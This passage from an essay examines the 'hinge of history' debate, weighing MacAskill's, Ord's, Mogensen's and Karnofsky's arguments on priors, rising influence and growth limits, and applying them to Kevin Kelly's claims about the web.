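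A simple case shows how much depends on this choice. A civilisation expects to last 10,000 centuries and is now in its hundredth. Its people believe that one century will settle everything after it and that none of the first 99 did. They then find evidence, with a Bayes factor of 100, that the present century is the decisive one.

| Prior | Chance before the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
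|---|---|---|
| Later centuries are likelier, in proportion to their number | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All remaining centuries are equally likely | 1 in 9,901 | 1 in 100 |
| Laplace's rule | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The evidence is the same in each row, but it leaves one group almost certain that their century is ordinary and another evenly divided.

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers about other superlatives. It would require the first person ever to live to put their chance of being the strongest person in history at 50%, even if they knew billions would follow. The result also depends on when the counting starts, which could be the origin of our species, the first farms or the first computers. Ord answered that he would use the rule only when one occurrence rules out later ones, or when nobody knows how many people there will be. He also objected that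 MacAskill's prior implies that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible.

Ord and MacAskill seem to be asking partly different questions. The first voyage round the world was likely to come fairly early in the history of ocean travel, but the year with the most such voyages could come at any time. Ord's prior suits extinction and lock-in, which are like the first voyage, while MacAskill's suits his question of when a given sum of money does the most good, which is more like the busiest year.

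### Whether influence keeps rising

MacAskill's second argument, which he thinks works whatever prior one chooses, is that influence has risen through history, mainly because knowledge has risen. We should therefore expect later people to have more influence than we do. A well-educated European in 1600 could do nothing about an asteroid, had no idea how long humanity might last, and probably thought slavery and torture were normal. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed their money on to us than tried to improve the distant future themselves. The gap is smaller for someone in 1970, but even then nobody had worked out that a nuclear war might cause a long winter. We still don't know, for instance, how well civilisation would recover from a catastrophe, and people in 2200 may think we got a lot wrong.

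Mogensen finds it strange that influence could rise over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. It can rise only because MacAskill's measure of influence leaves out what people achieve by investing, and Mogensen doubts that anyone can say exactly what investing is. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investing, but he seems to treat changing a society's values through a religion as direct spending, though it might have much the same effect. If investing meant anything done for the sake of the distant future, no such action could count towards people's influence.

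He also points out that MacAskill mostly compares the past with the present and rarely compares past centuries with each other. Even if 1600 was less influential than today, we have no evidence that 1200 was less influential than 1600, and a single comparison can't establish a steady trend.

Mogensen's last objection is the strongest. Suppose £100 did one unit of good in 1600 whether a donor spent it or invested it, and does ten units today either way. Influentialness has risen tenfold, but a donor today has no reason to prefer investing. The choice depends on how the two options compare now, and we can't learn that from the history of direct spending alone. MacAskill chose his definition of influentialness to help donors with that decision, so he can't easily dismiss the problem as a technicality.

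### Early, on one planet and growing fast

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in several ways. If humanity has a long future, we live very near its beginning. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach us all. The world economy is also tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread over many stars, so a given sum of money is a larger share of it today.

The rate of growth is the most striking of these. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which is less than its recent rate, for another 8,200 years. It would then be

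1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and even at the speed of light nobody could get beyond it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's whole world. Growth at this rate therefore can't last more than about 82 more centuries, unless long slumps interrupt it. Karnofsky concludes that this is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

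Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material, since a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one. Karnofsky addresses this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. For economic growth to continue, people would have to value what they got from a single atom more than everything the world now produces in a year, which is hard to imagine.

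In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky bases a prior on our early position in history. He thinks it reasonable to expect that humanity will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries. If the launch is equally likely in each of them, this century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15 to 30%, so he needs evidence with a Bayes factor of roughly 200 to 400. That is strong evidence for informal arguments to provide, but the factor is far smaller than 10 million.

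MacAskill regards fast growth as the best argument that we live at the hinge of history. If the future depends on how people handle a few crucial inventions, those inventions will most likely come while technology is advancing quickly. But he answers that this favours the next few thousand years as a whole, not the present in particular. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within the 10,000 years or so when rapid growth is possible. Spread evenly, that gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as Karnofsky's prior. Humanity could also remain on one planet for tens of thousands of years. And rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which lowers influence as MacAskill defines it.

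### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he had come to trust what forecasters call the inside view, which starts from how a particular thing works. In early 2020, for example, someone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. His argument against the hinge had relied on the outside view, which treats the present as one case among many and expects broad trends to continue. MacAskill had informally kept track of which approach predicted better, and he thought it was the inside view for the pandemic, solar power and AI.

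He admitted that he should have kept score more formally, and that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, did not share many of his new views. The successful forecasts he listed were about measurable things over months or years. They are good evidence about how fast AI will improve, but much weaker evidence about which century will matter most in a billion years.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research the world's AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%. They argue that if AI keeps growing at anything like that rate after it matches human researchers, technology could advance as far in ten years as it did in the last hundred. But people would not think or hold meetings ten times faster. If the last century had happened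 at that speed, President Kennedy would have had 31 hours to deal with the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that an intelligence explosion will force many decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons or who owns resources in space. The paper also responds to MacAskill's earlier argument for leaving decisions to wiser successors. It argues that some opportunities close early, so better-informed people or better machines may arrive too late to use them.

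In the interview, MacAskill also said the next five to ten years are special because AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which he called "a one-time change". This resembles Gordon's point that a household gets running water only once. But American factories also switched to electric motors only once, and larger changes followed.

### From influence to Kelly's claim

The argument about rising influence is irrelevant to Kelly's claim, because he did not say that people in 2005 could do more good with their money than anyone before or since. The network's birth could be a one-time event even if nobody alive at the time understood it well enough to improve it.

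The base-rate argument also has no force against the claim that this is the first network of its kind. Before looking at any evidence, it was very unlikely that we would be alive when the planet was first wired rather than in one of the many centuries that may follow. But that low probability isn't suspicious, since any particular order of a shuffled deck is also very unlikely, and people can check that the cables are there.

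The argument applies to Kelly's prediction that the Machine will rank as the largest and most surprising event on the planet, though the result depends on what we count. Kelly listed three earlier discontinuities, and his own interval implies about ten more before the observers he imagined look back. If each of the fourteen, including the web, was equally likely to be the greatest, the web started with a 1 in 14 chance, and a Bayes factor of only 13 would make the prediction as likely as not. These odds are much better than those from counting future people, mainly because Kelly looked three thousand years ahead rather than a billion. But the calculation accepts his list as given, and a longer list would lower the odds.

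MacAskill's suspicion applies most strongly to the belief that a new mind was emerging, since a web enthusiast in 2005 might well have believed this whether or not it was true.

Kelly has better support in the fact that everyone lives on one planet. MacAskill thinks it unusual that almost anyone can now reach almost anyone else at once, which the planetary network makes possible. This would remain roughly true if people settled the solar system, where messages would take hours at most. But if people ever settle other stars, the speed of light would prevent any later network from putting all of humanity in immediate touch again, whether or not the planetary network ever thinks.
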